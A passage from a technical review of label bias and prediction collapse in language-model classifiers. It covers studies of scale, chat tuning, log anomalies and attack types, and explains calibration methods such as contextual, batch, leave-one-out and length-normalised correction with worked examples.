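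At every k, the results should include the full confusion matrix and the share of unusable answers. For two classes, sensitivity and criterion, as defined in signal detection theory, would then show whether accuracy fell because the model distinguished the classes less well or because it favored one label more strongly. The test set must also be large enough to estimate the share of texts given each label precisely. With 200 texts, a predicted share near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

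Guo and Yuan's even-numbered sweeps come closest to this design. The alternating prompts were balanced, each larger prompt contained the smaller ones, and the label words and test texts stayed the same. However, each label pair had only one set of demonstrations in the two-class tests, and the alternating order never varied. A different set of film reviews might therefore change the number of examples at which Llama-3 recovers or LLaDA-Base reverses.

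## Do larger, instruction-tuned and current models still show it?

Much of the evidence so far comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, or from GPT-3 and other models released before 2025. Larger models and models tuned to follow instructions classify more accurately on average, and they show less label bias on some measures. In a 2026 test, however, a commercial model still gave one label to 92% of the texts in a balanced set.

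### Scale and instruction tuning in 2023 and 2024

In Reif and Schwartz's tests of ten models from 2023, the larger and the instruction-tuned models had a lower RSD, meaning their recall was more even across classes. But their BiasScore, the distance between the average label probabilities and an even split, was often higher.

Both can be true if a larger or tuned model draws more evidence e(x) from each text while its constant b also grows. Two of the imaginary models in the earlier table of RSD and BiasScore differ in this way. The model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 has a b of only 0.2, but it labels every text "yes" because it draws no evidence from the text that could outweigh b.

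The second model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 when "yes" is correct and 0.42 when "no" is correct, so its b is about 1.8. Its evidence, about ±2.1, is larger than b, so every answer is still correct. RSD falls from 1 for the first model to zero for the second, while BiasScore rises from 0.05 to 0.20.

Fei and colleagues tested GPT-3 at sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters and found no improvement as model size increased on tasks with strong domain-label bias, such as detecting hateful tweets. Larger models may learn the associations between vocabulary and labels that cause this bias just as well as smaller ones.

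### One model before and after chat tuning

Guo and Yuan provide a closer comparison, because one of their five models, LLaDA-Instruct, is the chat-tuned version of another, LLaDA-Base. The third diffusion model, iLLaDA, is the same size but was trained separately, from scratch, on 12 trillion tokens.

With twelve demonstrations in blocks of up to three, LLaDA-Base collapsed on six of the ten pairs of opposites that used the same film reviews, always toward the more positive word, such as "kind" or "rich". LLaDA-Instruct collapsed on the same six and on the pair "ancient" and "modern". iLLaDA collapsed on none, and its predicted shares stayed between 46% and 51%.

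Chat tuning changed the results for individual label pairs. With eight alternating demonstrations, LLaDA-Base and LLaDA-Instruct each gave one label to at least 80% of the texts for 14 of the 20 pairs, but only 12 pairs were the same. Tuning restored an even split for "easy" and "hard" and for "large" and "small". It also raised the share of texts labeled "true" rather than "false" from 41% to 96%, and the share labeled "cat" rather than "dog" from 58% to 82%.

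Without demonstrations, LLaDA-Instruct slightly favored "positive" over "negative", giving it an average probability of 0.56, but it had collapsed to "positive" by four demonstrations. iLLaDA started with a clearer preference and did not collapse on this pair. Guo and Yuan conclude that iLLaDA's ability to override a preference based on demonstrations comes from its pre-training, and that chat tuning does not provide it.

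This is plausible, but it rests on one tuned model and one alternative training run, which differed in more than its data. iLLaDA also collapsed on the safety task, answering "unsafe" for every text. Training history seems to affect which labels cause problems more than whether any do.

### Anomalies in computer logs

*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) asked language models whether five consecutive lines of a computer log showed an anomaly. The logs came from two large computing clusters (BGL and Thunderbird), a distributed file system (HDFS) and cloud software (OpenStack). Half of the 150 incidents from each source were anomalous, so an accurate model would answer "anomaly" about half the time.

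Without demonstrations, Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model from 2024, answered "anomaly" for 99.3% of the BGL incidents, 98.7% of the HDFS incidents and all of the OpenStack incidents. Its accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.7%. Its F1 for the "anomaly" class was still about 0.67, the score a model gets by always answering "anomaly" when half the incidents are anomalies.

The researchers called a result degenerate if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the incidents anomalous. For Mistral-Small and Qwen2.5-14B, another 2024 model, six of the eight zero-shot results were degenerate. When the same two worked examples were added to every prompt, both models had the opposite problem on HDFS and OpenStack. They rarely reported an anomaly, in one case for only 1.6% of incidents.

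Retrieval worked better. For each incident, a program found the three most similar past incidents and put them in the prompt with their correct labels. Only one of the eight results was then degenerate.

Patel and colleagues also ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from late 2025, once with each type of prompt. Without retrieval it labelled 51.8% of all incidents anomalous, which looks almost perfectly balanced. By source, the share ranged from 11% to 92%. The reported shares and F1 scores are enough to work out the underlying counts, shown here without and with retrieval:

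| Logs | Anomalies found (of 75) | False alarms (of 75) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 75 → 75 | 63 → 10 | 58% → 93% |
| Thunderbird | 75 → 75 | 54 → 13 | 64% → 91% |
| HDFS | 12 → 19 | 5 → 17 | 55% → 51% |
| OpenStack | 11 → 17 | 16 → 9 | 47% → 55% |

On BGL and Thunderbird, Claude Haiku 4.5 found every anomaly with either prompt, and retrieval removed most of the false alarms. Some of that gain may come from copying labels. The program never retrieved the incident itself, but Patel and colleagues did not rule out near-duplicates, whose labels would reveal the answer.

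On HDFS, retrieval raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.34 and the share labelled anomalous from 11% to 24%, closer to the true 50%, but accuracy fell. The model answered "anomaly" more often without getting better at recognising anomalies. Five lines may contain too little evidence, because HDFS labels apply to whole blocks of data whose log entries can be far apart.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and Claude Haiku 4.5 both overpredicted anomalies on BGL and Thunderbird and underpredicted them on HDFS and OpenStack. Patel and colleagues suggest that the direction of the skew may depend on the dataset. But Mistral-Small labelled nearly every HDFS and OpenStack incident anomalous, so the direction must depend on the model as well.

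### Attack types and ways to travel

Results can also differ sharply between classes in a single dataset. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* tested commercial models on 2,000 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into nine types. On bombings, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.95, DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.87, compared with 0.96 for the best fine-tuned model. On the residual class "Unknown", the same three commercial models all scored below 0.10.

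Rarity does not explain the difference. The sample contained about 230 "Unknown" incidents and only eight hijackings, yet Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.77 on hijackings, the highest of the nine models tested.

A very low F1 can mean that a model avoids a label or that it gives the label to the wrong texts. The paper has no predicted-label counts for these three models, but their accuracy sets a limit. Let c be the number of "Unknown" incidents that a model labels correctly and E its total number of errors. Every missed or wrongly assigned "Unknown" is one of those errors, so

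$$c \le \frac{F1 \times E}{2(1 - F1)}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F1 of 0.03 and made about 781 errors. Allowing for rounding in the F1, it found at most 14 of the 230 "Unknown" incidents, a recall of no more than about 6%. It could still have mislabeled many other incidents as "Unknown".

Summary scores gave a similar hint of skew in a study of travel. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *TransMode-LLM*, turned records from a US travel survey into short descriptions of a person and a trip. The models had to choose between car, SUV, pickup truck, van, school bus and walking. These are the zero-shot results for the largest sample:

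| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

o4-mini's weighted F1 was nine points above its macro-F1, so it did better on common ways to travel than on rare ones. GPT-4o's two scores were nearly equal, and both were far below its accuracy.

A model that recognised every walking trip and answered "car" for everything else would get almost the same three scores as GPT-4o. With the survey's mix of trips, its accuracy would be 0.46, its macro-F1 0.27 and its weighted F1 0.30. GPT-4o may therefore have treated most motor trips as car trips, though only a confusion matrix could confirm this.

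Even then, label bias would be a doubtful explanation. The example description in the study gives the person's age, household, income and distance travelled, but nothing about the kind of vehicle. When a text contains no evidence, the most common class is the best guess. Zhang and Xu also found in a pre-test that models took "car" to include SUVs, vans and pickup trucks.

Rare classes also count as much as common ones in macro-F1, despite having few test examples. Every accuracy for this sample is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 200 trips. Only about four of those would be school bus trips, yet that class makes up a sixth of macro-F1.

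### How good current classifiers can be

The most favourable evidence comes from Cook and Song, who reported in November 2026 on tests of eleven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. The most accurate model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 80.3% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 79.6 without any demonstrations, far higher than a model could score if its predictions collapsed on these datasets.

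Weaker bias could still be present. The film-review classifier in the confusion matrix above gave three quarters of a balanced set the same label, yet its macro-F1 was only two points below its accuracy. Averages over five datasets can also hide one skewed dataset. Cook and Song used one prompt for each method and dataset, so their results do not cover other label words.

Set-up can matter a great deal even for similar models. The chat-tuned version of Qwen 3.5 9B averaged about 75% accuracy in Cook and Song's best configurations. In Guo and Yuan's tests, the base version collapsed on 7 of 20 label pairs, including "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, when given eight alternating demonstrations. Cook and Song's prompts explained the task and listed the permitted labels, while Guo and Yuan's contained only demonstrations. Chat tuning, the instructions or both could account for the difference.

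None of these studies reports recall for each class, or the share of predictions each class received, for the largest closed models of late 2026. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* includes GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a classifier from OpenAI, but compares it with other vendors' models by test set, not by class. The closest evidence is Laubrock's finding that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other commercial models rarely labelled AI-written messages as "AI".

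### When the model and the annotators mean different things

The "Unknown" results could come from a bias against the word or from the models lacking information about how the human coders used the class. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* favours the second explanation.

The prompt makes this harder to judge. The main text describes it as zero-shot, but the version in the appendix includes five examples and an instruction to use "Unknown" for vague or unclear descriptions. None of the examples has that label, and models sometimes avoid labels that are missing from the demonstrations, as Liu found with "cat" and "dog". But the missing example is not a sufficient explanation, because no example shows a hijacking either, and Gemini 3 Flash recognised hijackings well.

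Other figures suggest that it is hard to tell from the text alone which incidents are labelled "Unknown". ConfliBERT, a model trained on thousands of coded incidents, correctly labelled 55% of the "Unknown" incidents in the full test set and labelled another 40% as armed assaults. The share of incidents coded "Unknown" also rose from 3.8% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards. The coders may have changed how they applied the label, or the news reports behind the database may have become less detailed.

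*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* examined how common such mismatches are by replacing the classifier in each of 24 papers published between 2024 and 2026 with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option without generating text. Jev received the papers' label definitions and no demonstrations.

Jev came within half a point of the published score, or beat it, on 12 of 46 test sets. For the other 34, the researchers assigned one main cause each:

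| Main cause of the shortfall | Test sets |
|---|---|
| An annotation rule that the label name does not state | 18 |
| A large set of labels with uninformative names | 4 |
| Probabilities too coarse for the paper's method | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 11 |

These causes are judgements that a language model drafted and one of the researchers checked, with moderate to good agreement (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect).

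A difference in definitions can easily be mistaken for label bias. In a dataset of implicit hate speech, annotators gave the label "Incitement to Violence" to 150 posts, while Jev gave it to 85. Jev applied the label's name literally, but the annotators also used it for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, whether or not they call for violence.

Adding a constant to the label's score could raise the count from 85 to 150. The extra posts would be those that Jev ranked next most likely to incite violence, which need not be the ones that promote hate groups. The predicted share would then be correct, but many labels would still be wrong.

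A label bias and a different definition of a label can also occur together. On TB-Dense, a dataset about the order of events in news stories, Jev had trouble with the label "VAGUE", which the researchers attribute to an unstated rule. Adjusting each label's score by a fitted constant still raised Jev's result from 54.3 to 60.0, closing about two fifths of the gap to the published score.

### A test to tell them apart

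The two explanations predict different results when someone changes one part of the set-up at a time:

| Change | If the model has a label bias | If it uses another definition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the text to classify | The same label still wins | No label should win consistently |
| Add a fitted constant to each label's score | Most errors disappear | The counts improve, but the wrong texts get the label |
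| State the annotators' rule | Little further gain | More of the right texts get the label |

Removing the text does not work as a test for a class such as "Unknown", because "Unknown" is a sensible answer to an empty description. Comparing a fitted constant with a stated rule is more informative. Guo and Yuan's collapsed models fit the label-bias column well. Subtracting a single constant restored an even split in all 45 collapsed conditions and good accuracy in 36 of them.

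The 24-paper study made a version of this comparison for Jev by adding 65 sentences that stated an annotation rule to the original questions. Scores that had already been corrected for class frequencies rose by another 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), so fitted constants could not replace the missing rules.

The support is modest, however. Deleting the same sentences from longer, optimised questions lowered scores by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. Optimising the questions had raised scores by 14.4 points overall, so most of the improvement came from other changes, such as examples or better structure.

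A stated rule also helps only if the model follows it. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested this with artificial support tickets. Each option had a name, "escalate" or "hold", and a written definition. Only the definition gave the condition for choosing that option, such as a customer on a certain plan asking for a refund.

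Replacing the two names with A and B, while leaving the definitions unchanged, raised accuracy in several models:

| Model | "escalate" / "hold" | A / B |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 74% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 88% |
| VON | 85% | 85% |

LAYA-TD and VON are small open models with the same kind of interface as Jev. VON was unaffected because its software leaves the names out of the model's input. When the researchers removed the names from LAYA-TD's input too, its accuracy no longer depended on them. Instructing LAYA-TD to ignore the names raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points, while replacing them raised it by 15.

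Azizi and colleagues distinguish this effect from a label prior, which, when strong, tends to make a model give the same answer whatever the ticket contains. A model that follows label names over definitions may base its answer on the ticket's content but still apply the wrong rule. To test for this, they recommend asking the same question twice with different names and identical definitions. If the probabilities change, the names are influencing the decision. This check needs no correct labels and works on closed models that return probabilities.

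Neutral label names can themselves lead to prediction collapse. Llama 3.1 8B was 64% accurate with "escalate" and "hold", but with A and B it gave the same answer to 98.6% of the tickets. Replacing meaningful names can also remove useful information. On ordinary tasks such as sentiment analysis, LAYA-TD's accuracy fell from 85% to 80% when letters replaced the class names.

A good test for the "Unknown" class would compare four prompts on the same incidents: the original, one with the database's full coding rule, one with a neutral name for the class, and one with both changes. Each prompt would need its own fitted constants. The models in that study already returned a probability for every attack type, so anyone with the saved answers could fit constants for the original prompt without running the models again. If those constants recovered most of the 230 incidents without losing much precision,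 label bias would be the better explanation. If only the coding rule recovered them, the models had been using a different definition of "Unknown" from the database's.

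## How well can the bias be corrected without training the model?

The constants that correct a label's score can come from labelled examples, but most methods estimate them from the model's own outputs. These methods measure the label prior, which is the probability the model gives each label when the input carries no information about the class, and divide each label's probability by its prior. Researchers call this label calibration.

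### Dividing out the label prior

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration, which measures the prior with a content-free input. In the two-demonstration film prompt shown earlier, they replaced the review to be classified with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

Suppose a real review then gets 60% for "Positive". Without a correction, the label is "Positive". Dividing by the prior gives

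$$\frac{0.60}{0.618} = 0.97, \qquad \frac{0.40}{0.382} = 1.05$$

so the label changes to "Negative". The review looked positive only because the prompt made everything look positive, including "N/A". In general, with p̂(y) as the estimated prior, the corrected prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \frac{p(y \mid x, P)}{\hat{p}(y)}$$

With two labels, this correction moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. In the simple model e(x) + b, it subtracts log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, as an estimate of b. It doesn't change the ranking of the reviews, so it helps only if the scores already separate the classes to some extent.

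Some methods subtract the prior instead of dividing by it. Both methods pick the same label when there are two labels whose probabilities sum to one, but they can differ when there are three. For example, if the prior is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and a text scores 0.66, 0.20 and 0.14, subtraction picks the first label and division picks the third. Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification.

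The methods differ mainly in where the correction comes from:

| Method | Basis of the correction | Data needed | Extra inputs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration (2021) | Placeholders such as "N/A" | None | 3 per prompt |
| Domain-context calibration (2023) | Random words from the dataset | Unlabelled texts | 20 per prompt |
| Batch calibration (2023) | Average over the texts to classify | About 10 unlabelled texts or more | None |
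| Leave-one-out calibration (2024) | The demonstrations in the prompt | None beyond the prompt | K per prompt |
| Integer programming (2024) | A search for weights that even out recall | From 10 to thousands of labelled texts | 1 per labelled text |
| Length-normalised calibration (2025) | Placeholders, with scores adjusted for label length | None | 5 per prompt |

### Placeholders and random words

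Zhao and colleagues averaged the label probabilities for three placeholders: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the correction, averaged over the six datasets they used for classification:

| Model | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2.7B | 43.1 → 51.9 | 39.0 → 53.4 | 46.1 → 60.7 | 50.0 → 63.6 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 45.5 → 62.1 | 67.7 → 74.6 | 67.2 → 76.3 | 71.4 → 77.3 |

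Contextual calibration was especially useful where the smaller model had repeated the label of its only demonstration. On the 14 encyclopedia topics, it raised accuracy with one demonstration from 25.9% to 61.6%. On news topics, Zhao and colleagues also used a labelled validation set to search for the best possible weights, and contextual calibration came close to the accuracy of those weights without using any labels.

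The choice of placeholder affects accuracy, however. With one film-review demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with "the" as the placeholder, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." If these inputs were all free of content, they should give nearly the same prior.

Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" on sentiment tasks introduced a new bias toward the positive class. The model probably associates "N/A" with mildly negative sentiment, which makes the estimated prior for "Negative" too high. A single random English word worked better than "N/A", and a longer string of random words worked better still.

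Their own method, domain-context calibration, draws the random words from the dataset's unlabelled texts. Each string r_j is as long as the average text, and the prior is the mean over M = 20 strings:

$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y \mid r_j, P)$$

The strings contain the dataset's vocabulary, so this estimate includes domain-label bias, the model's tendency to favor one label because of that vocabulary. With eight demonstrations, the method raised macro-F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J on 24 datasets and 18% for GPT-3 on fewer datasets.

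The two methods differed most on the three tweet tasks described earlier. Without demonstrations, domain-context calibration raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 56.0 to 65.9, while contextual calibration lowered it to 30.9. Predicting the same label for every input scores 33 on a balanced two-class test, so contextual calibration may have shifted most predictions to one label.

Random words from the dataset are a fair test only if the classes are about equally common. If 90% of the posts were hateful, most of the sampled words would come from hateful posts, which would raise the estimated prior for "hate". Dividing by that prior would then remove real evidence as well as bias.

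### Averaging over the texts to classify

Calibrating with content-free inputs can fail badly when the task is to compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, a dataset for judging whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in place of both the question and the sentence, the two are identical, so the model leans toward answering that they match, and the correction treats this lean as bias. On QNLI, the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, fell from 81.2% to 56.9% with contextual calibration and to 65.6% with domain-context calibration.

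Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs. It estimates the prior as the mean probability of each label over M real texts, which need no labels:

$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i, P)$$

The model has to process these texts anyway, so the correction adds almost no computation. A user can apply it after collecting all the texts, or update the mean as new batches arrive. About ten texts were enough for most of the gain.

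Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on 13 tasks with one demonstration per class. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 75.2 |
| Contextual | 62.4 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Prototypical | 67.7 | 76.1 |
| Batch | 74.4 | 81.1 |

Prototypical calibration fits a cluster of scores to each class, so the boundary between classes can be curved. It needed more than 500 unlabelled texts to become stable, and its results varied widely between sets of demonstrations.

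On one entailment task, batch calibration also recovered most of the accuracy that the model lost when emoji pairs replaced the usual labels. But it lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-L on three of the 13 tasks, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. A variant multiplies the prior by an adjustable strength before subtracting it. Choosing the strength on labelled texts raised the average for PaLM 2-S from 74.3% to 75.3%.

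The method's main weakness is its assumption that an unbiased model would use all labels equally on average. Take the 900/100 test set again, with a model that has no bias. It gives label A an average probability of 0.90 on A texts and 0.10 on B texts. The mean over the whole set is

$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.82$$

for A and 0.18 for B. Now consider a true A text that scores 0.70 for A. The model labels it correctly, but the correction gives 0.70/0.82 = 0.85 for A and 0.30/0.18 = 1.67 for B, so the label flips to B. The same happens to every A text that scores between 0.50 and 0.82. Without labels, the method cannot distinguish a model that favours A from a dataset that consists mostly of A.

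A user who knows the class mix can multiply the corrected scores by the class shares. In this example, that gives 0.77 for A and 0.17 for B, which restores the right label. Small batches carry a similar risk even when the data are balanced, because a random batch of ten texts from two equally common classes has seven or more from one class about a third of the time. A running mean reduces this risk as more texts arrive.

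### Why balanced predictions can still be wrong

Guo and Yuan tested the corrections on models that had collapsed. With eight alternating demonstrations, 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair had collapsed, judged by their label probabilities:

| Correction | Result in the 45 collapsed conditions |
|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Even split in 45, good accuracy in 36 |
| Contextual calibration | Repaired 16 |
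| A version of Holtzman and colleagues' correction | Repaired 4 |

The even split in all 45 conditions is largely a result of the correction method itself. Guo and Yuan subtracted the average log-odds over the test texts from each text's log-odds, which makes the new average exactly zero. Unless the log-odds are very skewed, about half of them must then be above zero and half below.

Suppose a model's log-odds for "circle" vary between 5 and 7 for reasons unrelated to the text's class, so it always answers "circle". Subtracting 6 produces about 100 "circle" answers and 100 "square" answers on 200 texts, but only about half of them are correct. The correction removes the constant b but doesn't change e(x), which in this case contains no evidence about the class.

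The recovery of accuracy in 36 conditions is therefore the stronger result, because it shows that these models still contained usable information about the texts while giving nearly all of them the same label. In the other nine conditions, the scores contained no information about the class after the correction, and in eight of them, none of the corrections helped.

Contextual calibration probably failed so often because the placeholders revealed only part of the bias. If a model's average log-odds are 6 and the placeholder gives a prior of 3, subtracting 3 leaves the model almost as collapsed as before. Guo and Yuan found that, in the most severe collapses, none of 18 conditions recovered when the placeholder accounted for less than 55% of the average log-odds, while four of five recovered when it accounted for at least 80%.

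The results were similar with four news topics. Batch calibration repaired nearly all the collapsed conditions, and contextual calibration failed.

The classes were equally common in both tests, which gives batch calibration an advantage. Both tests also used label probabilities, and the correction worked less well on the written answers of diffusion models. When Guo and Yuan applied it during generation, LLaDA-Base's share of "positive" answers fell from 89% to 51%, but the "circle"/"square" and "true"/"false" collapses did not change.

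### Using the demonstrations as test cases

The demonstrations in a few-shot prompt are real texts with known labels, so they can also serve to estimate the prior. The difficulty is that the model could copy their labels from the prompt. Leave-one-out calibration, which Reif and Schwartz proposed, removes one demonstration at a time and asks the model to classify it using the remaining K − 1. It then averages within each class before averaging over the classes:

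$$\hat{p}(y) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{\ell \in Y}\frac{1}{|D_\ell|}\sum_{i \in D_\ell} p(y \mid x_i, P_{-i})$$

D_ℓ is the set of demonstrations with label ℓ, and P₋ᵢ is the prompt without demonstration i. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 for each of three positive demonstrations and 0.5 for one negative demonstration. The plain mean is 0.80, but the mean of the two class averages is 0.70. The second mean is a better estimate of the bias because it does not depend on how many positive demonstrations are in the prompt.

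This two-step average also solves batch calibration's problem with skewed data. For the unbiased model on the 900/100 set, the class averages are 0.90 and 0.10, so their mean is 0.50 and the cut-off would not move.

On their 279 tasks, Reif and Schwartz compared leave-one-out calibration with the two methods that use artificial inputs. Contextual calibration brought little or no gain and made instruction-tuned models considerably more biased. Domain-context calibration helped most when the prompt had few or no demonstrations, but it mostly failed on instruction-tuned models with eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that placeholders and strings of random words were rare in the tuning data of these models, so the models' outputs on such inputs are a poor measure of their bias.

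With 8 or 16 demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration clearly did better than both, in performance and on the two measures of bias. It performed nearly as well as light fine-tuning on 16 examples and left less bias, but the RSD, the relative spread of recall across classes, remained considerable. Reif and Schwartz did not test batch calibration, which appeared at about the same time.

The method needs demonstrations of every class, because a class without any has no average. It also estimates the prior from a slightly different prompt than the one in use. Removing one example from a balanced prompt of eight leaves a 4:3 split and an odd number of demonstrations. Some of Guo and Yuan's models behaved very differently with odd and even numbers of demonstrations, so the estimated prior could be far off for those models.

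### How a correction can cause collapse

Contextual calibration can make a working classifier give the same label to every text. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* reports zero-shot results for the method with full label names, many of them several tokens long. On AG News, a balanced set of four news topics, all five models had a macro-F1 of 10.0 out of 100, which is the score for giving every text the same label. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, all five scored 1.0.

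These are the scores a model gets by giving the same answer to every input. The formula 2/(C(C + 1)) gives 0.100 for four classes and 0.0095 for 14. A model could reach such a score in other ways, but five different models would be very unlikely to reach the same two values unless each had collapsed. Before the correction, the same models scored 53 to 59 on AG News and 30 to 49 on DBpedia.

The cause is label length. The probability of a long label is a product of token probabilities, so any difference between a real text and a placeholder compounds with each token. Suppose a real text makes every token of every label 1.5 times as likely as "N/A" does. Dividing by the prior gives a one-token label a score of 1.5 and a four-token label a score of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, so the longer label is chosen even though the text favours neither.

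The paper illustrates this with a deliberately absurd label, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, added to five ordinary sentiment labels. When Llama 3.1 8B classifies an enthusiastic product review, contextual calibration raises the probability of the absurd label from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.99.

The paper's remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities before dividing. For a label with n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

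$$p_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x, P) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid x, P, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)^{1/n}, \qquad \text{score}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x, P)}{p_{\text{norm}}(y \mid \varnothing, P)}$$

where ∅ stands for the average over five placeholders. In the example with a factor of 1.5, both labels now score 1.5. In the Dickens test, the correct label, "very positive", gets 0.81 and the quotation 0.04.

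Length normalisation can be combined with any of the methods. The table gives the average macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on eight datasets with five demonstrations:

| Correction | Raw label probabilities | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| Contextual | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| Domain-context | 17.7 | 65.6 |
| Generative | 22.2 | 62.1 |
| Batch | 22.2 | 65.9 |

Generative calibration estimates the prior from texts that the model itself writes, 100 in this case. Length normalisation alone added half a point, while each correction without it removed more than 30 points. Combining normalisation with a correction added 8 to 12 points. Batch calibration without normalisation also scored 1.0 on DBpedia, so estimating the prior from real texts does not prevent this kind of collapse.

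Zero-shot results improved more, from 30.6 to 46.7 with length-normalised contextual calibration. The correction also raised the score of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B from 56.5 to 64.5 with five demonstrations.

But the correction can also make results worse. On AG News, with five demonstrations covering all four classes, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 83.8 to 78.0. According to the paper, the demonstrations had already shown the model every label, so the correction made unnecessary changes.

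### Evening out recall with labelled data

If labelled texts are available, a search can choose the correction by its results, without estimating a prior. Lin and You (2024), in *Balancing Class Accuracies for Language Models in Inference Time*, multiply each label's probability by a weight w_y and pick the label with the highest product. The weights come from a fixed scale, such as 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 1. The search looks for the set of weights that minimises

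$$Z = \text{error rate} + \beta \times \text{COBias} - \tau \sum_{j=1}^{C} \text{PMI}_j$$

COBias measures the gaps in recall between classes. PMI_j, the pointwise mutual information for class j, is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the predicted and true labels are both j and how often they would both be j by chance. The settings β and τ control the weight of each term.

Choosing whole-number positions on a scale to minimise a formula like this is a nonlinear integer programming problem. With 30 possible weights for each of 14 classes, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations. Lin and You therefore use simulated annealing, which changes one weight at a time and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. The search takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

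The method worked well on the news topics where Llama-2 13B had neglected technology. The counts below come from 5,000 test articles:

| Class | True number | Predicted, before → after | Recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,286 | 1,283 → 1,215 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Sports | 1,270 | 1,342 → 1,299 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Business | 1,204 | 2,129 → 1,244 | 0.97 → 0.85 |
| Technology | 1,240 | 246 → 1,242 | 0.19 → 0.84 |

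With the new weights, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 88.2%, and the number of technology articles the model labelled "Business" fell from 822 to 138. Recall fell somewhat for business articles, but by far less than it rose for technology articles.

With one demonstration, the same model's average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 59.4% to 69.2%, and its average COBias fell from 40.5 to 14.3 points. Llama-2 7B and the older GPT-2 XL improved by similar amounts.

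Making recall more equal across classes sometimes lowered accuracy. On RTE, a two-class entailment task, GPT-2 XL's gap in recall fell from 82.4 to 7.1 points, but its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.8%, which is close to guessing. The model's probabilities gave little evidence of the correct class, so reweighting them could do little to improve accuracy. On a set of biomedical questions, Llama-2 13B reached 70.4% accuracy with five demonstrations. The correction closed most of the gap between classes but reduced accuracy to 59.9%.

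Lin and You also ran the search without the COBias term, which raised accuracy for Llama-2 13B from 59% to over 75% and lowered COBias by 13 points. With all three terms and the same settings, accuracy rose by 8 points and COBias fell by 30. Leaving out the COBias term is therefore better for a user who cares only about accuracy.

With only ten labelled texts, the method reduced COBias by 9% to 72%, depending on the task. Gains in accuracy levelled off at around 500 texts, but some tasks needed several thousand for the largest reductions in COBias. The main results used up to 10,000 training examples per task. Someone with that many labels could also train a small classifier, so the method is most attractive when only a few hundred are available.

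### Correcting confidence instead of labels

"Calibration" more often means making a model's confidence match its accuracy, so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) describes a method for this called CalibFormer, a separate network with only 0.61 million parameters. It takes the model's predictions on the demonstrations, made one after another, together with the true labels, and estimates the probability that the answer for the new text is correct.

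The researchers trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten tasks, then used it on other models and tasks without further training. With random demonstrations, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 25.7 to 7.2 points for Phi-4-mini and from 12.2 to 4.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

CalibFormer's confidence correction does not remove label bias. It multiplies the log-scores of all labels by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring label never changes. Suppose a collapsed model labels every review in a balanced set "Positive" with 99% confidence. A perfect correction would lower the confidence to 50%, which matches the accuracy, but every review would still be labeled "Positive". The lower figure is useful mainly as a warning, since a user could send uncertain texts to a person or another model.

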